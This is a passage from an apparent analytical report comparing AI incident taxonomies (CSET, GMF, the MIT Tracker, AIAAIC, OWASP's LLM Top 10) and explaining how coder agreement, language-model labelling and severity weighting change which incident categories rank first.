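Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. Both kinds can be correct and still rank the same incidents differently. A taxonomy of causes could group a car that fails to detect a pedestrian with a hospital system that misses a tumour, while a taxonomy of harms could group the car crash with a poisoning that resulted from a chatbot's advice.

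The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is mainly about causes. Its three parts, described on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, cover what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. News articles rarely contain enough technical detail to settle the last two, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it.

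Whether these potential labels are counted affects the ranking. Generalisation failure, broadly a system's inability to cope with situations unlike those it learned from, is the most common known failure, with 68 incidents. It is followed by unsafe exposure or access with 47, lack of transparency with 42 and distributional bias with 39. Adding the potential labels would give distributional bias another 25 and move it from fourth place to second, provided that no incident has the same failure marked as both known and potential. A reader who wants only well-supported causes would therefore see bias as a smaller problem than a reader who accepts probable ones.

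GMF is also hard to apply to crime. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is meant to identify technical failures, but AIID includes many incidents in which the technology worked as its user intended. A deepfake that convinces its victim, for example, has worked as intended. Scams and political fakes were the two largest groups in Atherton's August roundup, and a chart of technical failures would leave out most of those incidents.

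CSET's taxonomy is mainly about harm. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, and *intangible* harm, which usually cannot be observed directly. Death, injury, financial loss and property damage are tangible, while discrimination, harmful content and civil rights violations are intangible. CSET separated the two because its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, and because different organisations are more likely to agree on whether someone broke an arm than on whether someone suffered distress.

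The entry rules for the two types also differ. For tangible harm, annotators must find a specific, identifiable victim, and they separate actual harm from near misses and other potential harm. For intangible harm, they only need to describe the affected group, and they don't separate actual from potential harm. Comparing confirmed tangible harm with all intangible harm would therefore make the intangible total look larger than it would under equal rules.

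Psychological harm was the second most common harm type in the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, with 18 incidents, just behind harm to social or political systems with 19. The second edition recorded three intangible harms of special interest, and psychological harm was not among them. Hoffmann and Frase explain that they chose harms that were fairly common, important to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. Someone who compared only the named categories in the two editions might have thought that psychological harm had disappeared.

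The MIT Tracker's harm taxonomy has ten original categories, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative took from CSET, and three that it added: psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation. The Tracker needs this taxonomy because a chart of the MIT domains cannot show how many people died. As Mylius explains, the domains describe types of risk and have no categories for physical harm or financial loss.

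The MIT taxonomy also has a separate set of causal categories for whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. AI was the main cause in 699 of the 988 older incidents, and humans were in 281. The outcome was unintentional in 560 and intentional in 416.

Despite these figures, Malicious Actors ranks first by domain because it contains many of the intentional incidents, while unintentional ones are spread over several domains, including system safety, discrimination and misinformation. The causal categories also overlap. At least 127 intentional incidents must have had AI as the main cause, even if every incident with a human or "other" cause was intentional.

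Mylius's classifier appears to assign each incident only its most relevant domain. The counts for each causal question add up to 988, and the counts for the five largest domains are consistent with that total. The harm taxonomy allows several labels per incident. For example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring system wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, involved both financial loss and discrimination. It can count toward both harms, but it can have only one domain, which could be discrimination, system failure or perhaps another.

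None of the 23 subdomains on AIID's page is called "other", so an unusual incident has to go into one of the named ones. The broadest is lack of capability or robustness, which is also the largest in the older counts. Some of its incidents may be there because no other subdomain fit better.

### Two incidents under every scheme

In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had trouble recognising people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it identified the victim too late. In 2019, criminals used a deepfake to cheat a British company out of several hundred thousand dollars. Both incidents are in AIID. The table applies each scheme's written rules to them, so the labels may differ from those that coders assigned.

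| Scheme | Uber crash | Deepfake scam |
|---|---|---|
| AIID's types of incident | Failure | Misuse |
| OECD AIM | Incident, harm to health | Incident, harm to property |
| AIAAIC | Harm to an individual | Financial harm |
| CSET | Tangible, physical health | Tangible, financial loss |
| GMF | Autonomous driving, object detection, probably generalisation failure | No clear technical failure |
| MIT causal categories | AI, unintentional, timing disputed | Human, intentional, after release |
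| MIT domain | System safety | Malicious Actors |
| MIT Tracker harm taxonomy | Physical harm | Financial loss |

CSET's annotators would first check for a victim, an actual or potential harm, an AI system and a direct link between the system and the harm. The crash meets all four conditions. The pedestrian died, and earlier recognition might have saved her. A driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 does not meet them all, according to Hoffmann and Frase. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance.

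The scam also meets CSET's conditions, because the deepfake persuaded the company to pay. CSET therefore classes both the crash and the scam as tangible harms at its top level. It separates them only at the next level, where the crash is a physical harm and the scam a financial one.

Under GMF, the annotator can record the crash in detail, from the system's purpose to the likely technical cause of the failure. For the scam, the annotator might enter "voice generation" as the system's purpose but would have no failure to record. If GMF were the only taxonomy, the scam would count for little or nothing in a ranking of causes.

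Under the MIT domains, the two incidents fall into the two largest categories in the older counts, which are also the closest in size. The causal category for the crash is not entirely clear. MIT's researchers count a system as deployed when end users, not just its developers, are using it. Uber was still testing the car, so a strict coder could file a death on a public road under "pre-deployment", along with problems that engineers find in the laboratory.

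AIAAIC's categories don't fit the scam well. It divides external harm into individual, societal and environmental harm, and lists financial harm under "internal" harms, together with reputational, operational and legal ones. If "internal" refers to the organisation running the AI system, that means the criminals, who made money. A coder would have to either file the victim's loss as internal anyway or treat a company as an individual.

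### Why AIID hosts several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves these differences unresolved. Its *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes and makes each scheme's contributors responsible for it. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement, arguing that several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. They see conflicting *definitions* of an incident as a practical problem, since a definition can determine who must report what.

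The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires the categories in a new taxonomy to be clear enough to settle disputes, politically neutral and reasonable in number. The taxonomy must not largely duplicate an existing one. The policy also gives preference to contributors who will keep classifying new incidents.

| Scheme | Main basis for sorting | Labels per incident | Residual category | Coders | AIID incidents covered |
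|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | Harm | Several | "Other" | Two people, then peer review | 214 |
| GMF | Purpose, technology and technical cause | Several | None described, but uncertain labels marked "potential" | Human annotators | 188 |
| MIT domains | Type of risk | Apparently one | None | Language model | 988 on AIID's page, 1,600 in the Tracker |
| MIT causal categories | Who or what caused it, intent and timing | One per question | "Other" | Language model | 988 on AIID's page |
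| MIT Tracker harm taxonomy | Harm and its severity | Several | None among its 13 types | Language model | 1,600 in the Tracker |

The figures for CSET and GMF come from Paeth and colleagues and date from September 2024, when AIID had 759 incidents and each taxonomy covered a quarter or slightly more of them. By November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800, and the same classifications would cover only about 12 and 10 percent of the archive.

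CSET reports that its annotators applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. That total is higher than the 214 in the table and may include incidents from the first edition. The MIT Tracker still uses the categories, but it adds three types of harm and uses a language model instead of two human annotators. AIID still lists GMF among its applied taxonomies, although there is no sign that annotators have kept up with new incidents in the archive.

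The MIT Tracker has the widest coverage, with labels for roughly seven in eight AIID incidents. The 988 classifications on AIID's own page cover just over half of the incidents and end around April 2025. Someone who used that page to find the largest domain would miss the later rise in fraud.

Comparing the leading categories of different taxonomies is also risky because the taxonomies cover different sets of incidents. Autonomous driving is the most common purpose in GMF, with 37 incidents, followed by face recognition with 24 and chatbots with 18. Fraud is the largest subdomain in the MIT Tracker's later figures. Much of this difference probably comes from which incidents were classified, rather than from GMF sorting them by purpose and the Tracker by risk. GMF's annotators had classified 188 incidents by September 2024, before most of the AI scams now in the archive were added.

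## Whether coders agree on the category

Two people can apply the same clear codebook to the same news article and still put the incident in different categories, and so can a person and a language model. If they disagree often enough, the largest category depends on who did the coding. Researchers test for this by having several coders label the same records separately and comparing the results.

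### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of records on which two coders agree, but it can look impressive when one answer is very common. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 incidents "misinformation" and pick them at random. They would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both would usually answer no. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement:

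κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of records on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. In this invented example, two coders sort 100 incidents into three categories.

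| | B: fraud | B: system failure | B: misinformation | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud | 46 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| A: system failure | 0 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| A: misinformation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| B's total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 46 + 36 + 2 = 84 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.42. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.72. The statisticians Landis and Koch label values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect".

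But the coders hardly agree about misinformation. Each used the label for ten incidents, and only two of those incidents were the same. Treating misinformation as a separate yes-or-no question gives a kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.84 for fraud and 0.83 for system failure. This disagreement is hard to see in the overall figure because most of the records are fraud or system failure, and in the totals because both coders report ten misinformation incidents.

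When a record can have several labels, researchers often use the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder labels the retired teacher's deepfake case "fraud" and "misinformation" and another labels it "fraud" and "malicious use", they share one label out of three, and the Jaccard index is 0.33. Researchers can average the scores of all records, or they can divide the total number of shared labels by the total number of distinct labels, counted record by record, which gives more weight to records with many labels. The index does not count labels that both coders left out as agreement, and it does not correct for chance, so a Jaccard score of 0.7 does not mean the same thing as a kappa of 0.7.

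### Results of the published tests

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports one of the most detailed tests of coder agreement. Two annotators separately labelled 300 records of responses to AI incidents, choosing up to five of 32 types for each. Of the 1,417 labels that at least one annotator chose, both chose 931, a pooled Jaccard index of 0.66. They chose exactly the same set of types for only 81 records. Their pooled kappa was higher, at 0.76, because it also counts agreement on the many types neither annotator chose. For one type, "conflict of interest protections", kappa was only 0.17. The researchers designed the sample to include 10 to 50 examples of most types, so the scores for single types are rough.

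Such disagreement could change which category ranks first. In the AIID records, a language model applied the label "incident investigation" 482 times and "incident reporting" 474 times, so changing a few labels would reverse their order. Investigation also leads in the AIAAIC and OECD AIM records, which makes its lead less likely to be a fluke. However, the same model labelled all three collections and could have over-applied that label each time.

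Mengesha and colleagues tested whether coders could pick out the incidents that fit a precise question. Three people judged incidents for a question about injuries and damage involving self-driving vehicles, and four judged them for one about chatbots and self-harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, judged the same incidents once. A full match had to involve both the right subject and the right risk event. The table shows the average kappa for pairs of people and for person-model pairs.

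| Decision | Vehicles: two people | Vehicles: person and model | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: person and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right risk event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The model did well on full matches for both questions. But it agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other about whether a vehicle incident involved injury or damage, the harm the researchers wanted to count. Some of that gap may come from its instructions to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. Those two answers count as the same in a full match but as different in the scores for subject and risk event.

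These averages come from very few people. One person and the model agreed perfectly on the full matches for chatbots, and the researchers suspect this person may have seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that pair, the other three pairs average about 0.75. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check and recommend at least five raters, a second model and a repeat run.

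Agreement can fall sharply when categories become more detailed. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify what British companies write about AI in their annual reports, and compared its labels with human labels for 474 passages. The average Jaccard index was 0.73 for broad types of mention, such as adopting AI or describing a risk from it, but only 0.33 for ten categories of risk.

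Jaworski and Sutton think the model often added valid labels that the annotator had missed. If the annotator chose only "cybersecurity" and the model added "operational" and "regulatory", for example, the index would be 0.33 even if all three labels fit. Even valid additions would change the ranking, because categories that usually appear as a second or third label would grow the most. In the 2025 reports, strategic risk leads cybersecurity by 27.4 to 25.7 percent, a gap too small to trust at this level of agreement.

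More detailed categories give coders more boundaries to disagree about. Merging two categories removes any disagreement over which of the two applies, so a chart of the 7 MIT domains should be more reliable than a chart of the 24 subdomains. For example, a coder who confuses fraud with cyberattacks makes an error in the subdomain chart but not in the domain chart, because both subdomains belong to Malicious Actors.

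Some tests of coder agreement use too few records to support a ranking. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) had three coders apply a new taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases. Their Jaccard scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every one, though the engineer found four of the incidents ambiguous. The author considers this strong evidence that the classes are clear. But two coders who agree on 86 percent of incidents in the long run would agree on every incident in a random sample of 20 about 5 percent of the time.

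Testing a model on the records used to develop it can also inflate the score. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between a model's labels and the researchers' agreed labels for the work tasks involved in 100 incidents. The researchers had used the same 100 incidents to finalize the model's instructions, so agreement may be lower on new incidents.

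### Missing scores for the main databases

There seems to be no published agreement score for CSET's annotations or for the coding of the MIT Repository. CSET had two people annotate each incident before a peer review, so it should have the data to calculate one. Since the annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, separate scores for tangible and intangible harm would show how much less reliable the intangible totals are.

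AIAAIC's volunteers measured agreement while developing its current taxonomy of harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds of testing, in which the volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of coders, and the group used low scores to find unclear definitions and rewrite them. The account of the testing does not give the scores. All the coders belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy, so even if they scored highly, outsiders might not agree as much.

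The MIT AI Risk Initiative has made conflicting statements about its Tracker. In June 2026, it said on its page for searching individual incidents that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article was forthcoming. In November 2026, it still said on its overview page that it had not completed a systematic validation study.

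The more cautious statement is the one to rely on, because the promised article does not seem to have appeared and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has publicly described only one comparison with experts, a pilot with 10 incidents in preparation for a larger study. The claim about experts may rest on that pilot, although the Initiative does not say so. If each incident has one subdomain, the pilot covered at most 10 of the 24 subdomains.

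In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of the Tracker's severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. On a five-point scale, a one-point error can move an incident into or out of the Tracker's chart of severe and catastrophic harm. The Initiative also warns that language models tend to use only a narrow part of a rating scale. A model that avoids the top of the scale would undercount severe incidents, and checking more records would not fix that error.

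### How disagreement changes the totals

Random coding errors partly cancel out. Suppose a database has 300 fraud incidents and 200 system failures, and coders put 10 percent of each in the other category. Fraud loses 30 and gains 20, so the totals become 290 and 210. The lead shrinks from 100 to 80, but fraud stays first. If the coders instead label 20 percent of the fraud incidents as system failures and make no errors in the other direction, the totals become 240 and 260, and system failures rank first.

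*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) has an example of errors that cancel. Several language models and one researcher judged whether 100 incidents involved people relying too much on AI. Both the models and the researcher found 37 such incidents, but only 26 were the same. The models wrongly included 11 and missed 11, at least by the researcher's judgment, so the total was right even though kappa was only 0.53. (The paper also describes the sample as half positive and half negative by the models' labels, which does not fit a total of 37.)

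*Precision* and *recall* measure these two kinds of error. Precision is the share of records in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of records belonging there that the coder found. Both are 26/37, or 0.70, in the overreliance test. Multiplying a category's observed count by its precision gives the number of correct labels, and dividing that by recall adds the records that the coder missed:

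corrected count = observed count × precision ÷ recall

In the following invented example, fraud leads until the correction puts system failure first.

| Category | Observed count | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 300 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 250 |
| System failure | 270 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 300 |

The coder finds nearly all the fraud but also puts 60 other incidents in that category. It misses 57 system failures and wrongly adds only 27 other incidents to that category. A category with high recall but much lower precision is overcounted, because it includes many records that belong elsewhere.

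The same thing happened with the company reports. Jaworski and Sutton give each broad label's precision and recall, and the number of passages it applies to according to their human reference. These figures are enough to estimate roughly how often the model used each label.

| Label | Human reference | Precision | Recall | Model's count (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mentioned only in general terms | 159 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 263 |
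| Company uses AI | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 250 |
| Not about AI | 165 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 172 |
| Risk from AI | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 119 |
| AI supplier | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 45 |

Passages that are not about AI form the largest group in the human reference but the third largest in the model's labels. Among passages about AI, the order of the categories is the same in both. The model also labelled 40 passages as describing actual harm from AI, and all 40 labels were wrong. A rare category is especially prone to this error because even a small share of the other records, if mislabelled, can outnumber the real cases.

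A corrected count is only as reliable as the test used to estimate the coder's accuracy. If a coder is right about 40 of 50 records in a category, its precision is 0.80, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. In the invented example above, that range alone would put the corrected fraud count between about 210 and 277. If recall for system failure were also 0.90 instead of 0.81, that category would have only 270 incidents, and fraud could still rank first.

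Precision also changes as a category becomes more or less common. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of fraud cases and wrongly labels 5 percent of everything else as fraud. If fraud makes up a tenth of the records, its precision is 0.67. If fraud makes up half, the same model's precision is 0.95. Someone who corrects today's fraud total using precision measured on older incidents, from before the rise in AI scams, could therefore lower the total too much.

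Zhang and colleagues report test results for RiskNet's categories as a whole, but not for each category. They tested the model that labelled the full collection using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect coder. For domains, the F1 score was 0.67 when they pooled all the labels and 0.61 when they gave each domain equal weight. For subdomains, the two scores were 0.58 and 0.37, which suggests that the model did worst on rare subdomains. The two largest subdomains, lack of capability and cyberattacks, are only 1.6 percentage points apart, so readers can't tell which is actually larger without separate precision and recall for each.

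The MIT Tracker has no published precision or recall for its categories either, but we can calculate how large an error would change its ranking. In the later snapshot, fraud had 329 incidents and lack of capability had at most about 268. Fraud would lose its lead if the model overcounted it by about 23 percent relative to lack of capability. In the older domain counts, Malicious Actors led system safety by 283 to 261, so a relative overcount of about 8 percent would be enough. Errors of this size are plausible, since Jaworski and Sutton's model overcounted companies' use of AI by about 70 percent, though on a different task.

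### Can language models code as well as people?

The case for using language models is partly practical. CSET's annotators stopped after nearly 300 incidents, while the MIT Tracker covers 1,600. Mylius points out that a model can also reclassify old records whenever the taxonomy changes.

Some test results are also encouraging. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the model's kappa was 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, higher than the 0.76 between the two annotators. An accurate coder would produce this pattern. For example, if two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 percent of records and make independent mistakes, they will agree with each other on 68 percent of records, but a coder who is always right will agree with each of them on 80 percent.

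A model can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still produce a different ranking. For example, a database might hold 500 incidents, of which 180 are clearly fraud, 220 are clearly misinformation and 100 could be either. If two people each toss a coin for every unclear case and a model always chooses fraud, any two of the three coders will agree on about 450 incidents, with a kappa of about 0.80. But each person will count about 230 fraud and 270 misinformation incidents, while the model will count 280 and 220, which makes fraud the largest category instead of misinformation.

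A more capable model would not necessarily solve this, because the unclear cases have no correct answer until someone writes a rule for them. It should make fewer plain mistakes, though, so a poor result for one model may not hold for its successors. Bieringer and colleagues found a Jaccard index of only about 0.55 between ChatGPT and their human coders, and concluded that language models should only assist human annotators.

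The way researchers collect human labels can also affect how often coders agree. For RiskNet's test set, a language model drafted the labels before two experts reviewed each incident. The experts' kappa of 0.74 therefore doesn't show how often they would have agreed without the drafts. If each expert left a random 90 percent of the drafts unchanged, they would agree on at least 81 percent of incidents, even if they never made the same correction. They would also agree on any wrong draft labels that both missed. Zhang and colleagues did not test experts working without drafts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

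The annotators in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* did not see the model's labels, but they read a list of responses that a model had extracted from each news article, not the article itself. The researchers had a different model check 375 of these extracted statements against the articles, and it judged 87 percent faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the source of a claim, and the errors were concentrated in articles in languages other than English. Annotators could not notice what was missing from the list, so they and the model could agree on a label that the article did not support.

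Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Lambros and Wilson had three models label each incident and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. The OECD described a two-step check in which one OpenAI model discards news events that seem irrelevant and a larger OpenAI model reviews the rest. The larger model can remove events that the smaller one wrongly kept, but it never receives those the smaller one wrongly discarded. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text. If they all tend to label any deepfake as misinformation, they will agree and still undercount fraud.

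To find such errors, people have to go back to the original articles and check a random sample of the records on which the models agree. Jaworski and Sutton reviewed every passage on which their annotator and the model disagreed, and corrected the human labels where the model seemed right. They had no second annotator, and with this procedure any mistake that the annotator and the model shared stayed in the final reference labels. The precision and recall they report may therefore make the model look more accurate than it is.

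## What happens when the same records are sorted again

Even a coder who made no mistakes would have to choose whether to sort incidents by type of risk, whether anyone intended harm, which legal rules apply, or what the AI system was for. Each choice would produce its own leading category.

### The MIT Tracker's other classifications

The MIT Tracker sorts one set of incidents in all these ways. The table's figures come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, written when the Tracker held about 1,217 incidents. The headlines are invented.

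| Sorted by | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Malicious Actors leads with 35 percent | Criminals and propagandists are the biggest AI problem |
| Intent | 51 percent intentional | Most AI incidents are deliberate |
| Timing | 2 percent before release, almost all the rest after | AI goes wrong once it reaches the public |
| EU AI Act level | 35 percent high-risk, 3 percent unacceptable | More than a third of incidents involve high-risk AI |
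| Purpose of the system | Deepfake video generation is the most common | Deepfake video is the leading AI threat |

Someone who read only one of these headlines might want more money for fraud investigators (the first), monitoring of products after release (the third), enforcement of the EU's AI law (the fourth), or rules for companies that make video generators (the last).

The same figure, 35 percent, appears twice, but it probably describes two rather different groups of incidents. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, mainly by what people use them for. It deals with most deepfakes by requiring disclosure, so many deepfake scams would count as Malicious Actors without being high-risk. The same row supports the opposite headline, since 62 percent of incidents fall outside the Act's two strictest levels.

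Relabelling about 6 to 18 of the 1,217 incidents would remove the majority for intentional harm. In the older set of 988 incidents, unintentional harm led by 57 to 42 percent.

The result of sorting by purpose depends on how finely the Tracker divides AI-made media. Deepfake video is the largest single purpose, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents. Merging these purposes would create a category with a larger share than Malicious Actors had in the snapshot.

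The shares of incidents at the EU risk levels have since changed, and the addition of less risky incidents can hardly explain it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts 26 percent of incidents at the high-risk level, down from 35 percent, and 5 percent at the unacceptable level, up from 3. But 35 percent of the earlier total was about 426 incidents, and 26 percent of the current 1,600 is about 416. Even allowing for rounding, the Tracker gained nearly 400 incidents but at most about 10 high-risk ones. Either almost none of the new incidents was high-risk, or the language model moved older incidents to other levels.

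Relabelling seems more likely, because these levels are hard for language models to apply. In a pilot with 10 incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight models with the consensus of two experts. On the EU levels, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the Initiative wrote clearer instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus as closely as the two experts had agreed with each other. In June 2026 the Initiative announced that it would reclassify the whole archive with an updated choice of model and revised instructions. It does not say whether the current percentages reflect the reclassification, and it has published no table of how many incidents moved between levels.

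### Rankings by severity of harm

Ranking incidents by severity might guide priorities better than counting them, since a count gives a lost-dog scam the same weight as a death. The Tracker has the ratings needed for such a ranking. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of these ratings, used an export of 44,940 ratings, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents. For each of ten types of harm, an incident had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the report.

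These ratings don't rank all harms on a single scale, because Mylius does not claim that the levels are equivalent across types. A 4 for privacy need not be as bad as a 4 for physical injury. The two experts in the pilot also agreed only weakly on severity. Their weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, was 0.31 for severity, compared with 0.56 for the EU levels.

Some results are too lopsided for these problems to change. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* rates only one incident above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, so that type of harm would rank last or nearly last in almost any ordering by direct severity. This is largely because the AI Incident Database's entry rules exclude most pollution from data centres.

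The Malicious Actors domain also looks important by this measure. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, it accounts for a growing share of the incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of several types. This is some evidence that petty scams are not the only reason the domain has the most incidents, although its share of these harmful incidents could still be smaller than another domain's.

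A severity ranking also depends on how many points each level is worth. Suppose a database has 100 scams rated 2 and 30 crashes rated 5. If the ratings are used as points, scams lead 200 to 150. If a rating of 5 is worth 10 points instead, crashes lead 300 to 200. The ratings give only an order of severity, so they can't be used to determine which point values are right.

There is a way to find rankings that don't depend on the points. Let Nₖ be the number of incidents in a category rated k or higher, and let wₖ be the points for level k, with w₀ = 0. The category's total is then:

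Total = Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₋₁) × Nₖ

As long as worse levels are never given fewer points, every bracket is zero or positive. So if one category has at least as many incidents as another at every threshold, its total is at least as high under any such scale. In the example, scams have more incidents rated 1 or higher, but crashes have more rated 5, so which category ranks higher depends on the scale.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* treats the five levels as ordered groups instead of adding them as scores. *AI Harmonics* (2025) places groups of people in order of severity, then ranks categories of harm by how often they affect each group. This avoids arbitrary scores, but someone still has to decide the order of the groups.

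Weighting incidents by severity makes little difference when nearly all of them have low ratings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared monthly counts of self-driving vehicle incidents with severity-weighted totals. Raters had classed 96 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor. Even so, the counts had levelled off while the weighted totals seemed to be rising, though the rise was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.078). A few serious crashes could produce that difference.

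Adding types of harm can also increase the number of incidents counted as severe, even when no new incidents occur. The Tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating for any type, and the Initiative has expanded its list from 10 types to 13. If the older ratings stay the same, the longer list can raise an incident's highest rating but can't lower it. For example, a fake nude of a student might have low ratings for all 10 original types but a 4 for psychological harm, one of the three additions, and would then count as severe.

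### The OWASP ranking of security risks

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a ranked *Top 10* of risks in applications built on large language models. Companies use it to decide which risks to test for and guard against. The 2026 edition appeared in August. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the project, compared the experts' ranking with incident records in an analysis separate from the official list.

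There were 20 candidate risks at the start. Ten came from the previous list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the working group had folded into broader ones. About 29 practitioners scored the importance of each candidate. For the incident ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 came from public databases of software flaws and only 342 from AIAAIC, which covers wider harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

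They then adjusted the counts for labelling errors and estimated a range of plausible ranks for each risk. These five risks had the largest disagreements, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
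| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Across the 17 risks with usable data from both kinds of source, weighted kappa was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The two rankings might agree no more than chance, or they might agree moderately well. They did agree on some risks, such as sensitive information disclosure, which was near the top of both.

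Some of the disagreement has causes other than categories. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection has few public incidents because companies defend against it, and that memory poisoning and tool exploitation are too new to have many recorded incidents. Experts can worry about a risk before it causes much harm, and a list meant to warn people should probably allow for that.

The official method gives the expert vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. In the published list, prompt injection is first and misinformation is seventh. Lambros and Wilson found that the last four risks, including misinformation, were too close to rank.

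This weighting could not undo the effects of deciding which categories to list. Experts ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth, but it is missing from the published ten because the working group held back all six new candidates. The rules for merging risks also favour broad categories, because a category that absorbs a narrower risk gains that risk's incidents and takes the better of the two expert ranks.

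### Overlapping and out-of-scope records

Misinformation's high rank by incidents depends partly on how deepfakes are labelled. The misinformation category covers false or misleading output, weaponised abuse covers hostile uses of AI, and cross-modal safety bypass covers attacks involving images, video or audio. Lambros and Wilson point out that a political deepfake fits all three. Since each record gets only one label, the category the classifier assigns most often to these cases gains records that could have gone to the other two. They acknowledge that their correction for labelling errors cannot fix this, because their human reviewer also found the cases hard to separate.

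Their explanation for the size of these categories is incomplete, though. They attribute the 863 incidents under weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and disinformation. AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in all, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from databases of software flaws. Some of those may describe hostile uses of AI, but many are probably in the wrong category.

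A similar problem affects the 2,394 records, or 36 percent of the total, that fit none of the 20 risks. Lambros and Wilson describe them as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and mistaken face recognition. At least 2,052 of them must also have come from the software databases, which Lambros and Wilson searched for terms such as "machine learning". That search would bring in ordinary flaws in any product that mentions AI, and the 2,394 records probably include far more of these flaws than cases of discrimination.

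The accuracy of the labels also varied widely. Precision, the share of records placed in a category that belong there, was 93 percent for prompt injection, 44 percent for cross-modal safety bypass, 31 percent for hidden context exposure and 13 percent for vector and embedding weaknesses. The estimate of 33 percent for one of the narrower risks rested on a single check.

All 323 separate precision checks used records from the software databases, so nobody measured precision for the AIAAIC records. Lambros and Wilson assumed it averaged 50 percent. For 16 of the 20 risks, they had no direct measure of what share of the relevant AIAAIC records the classifier found, so they assumed an average of about 1 percent. With those averages, the usual correction would count each AIAAIC record as about 50 incidents (0.5 divided by 0.01). The full model uses a range of values, and Lambros and Wilson do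 not say which four risks had better data. Still, an assumption this strong could easily push a category up the ranking, and the effect would be largest for categories that draw on news about deepfakes.

### Two apparent inconsistencies

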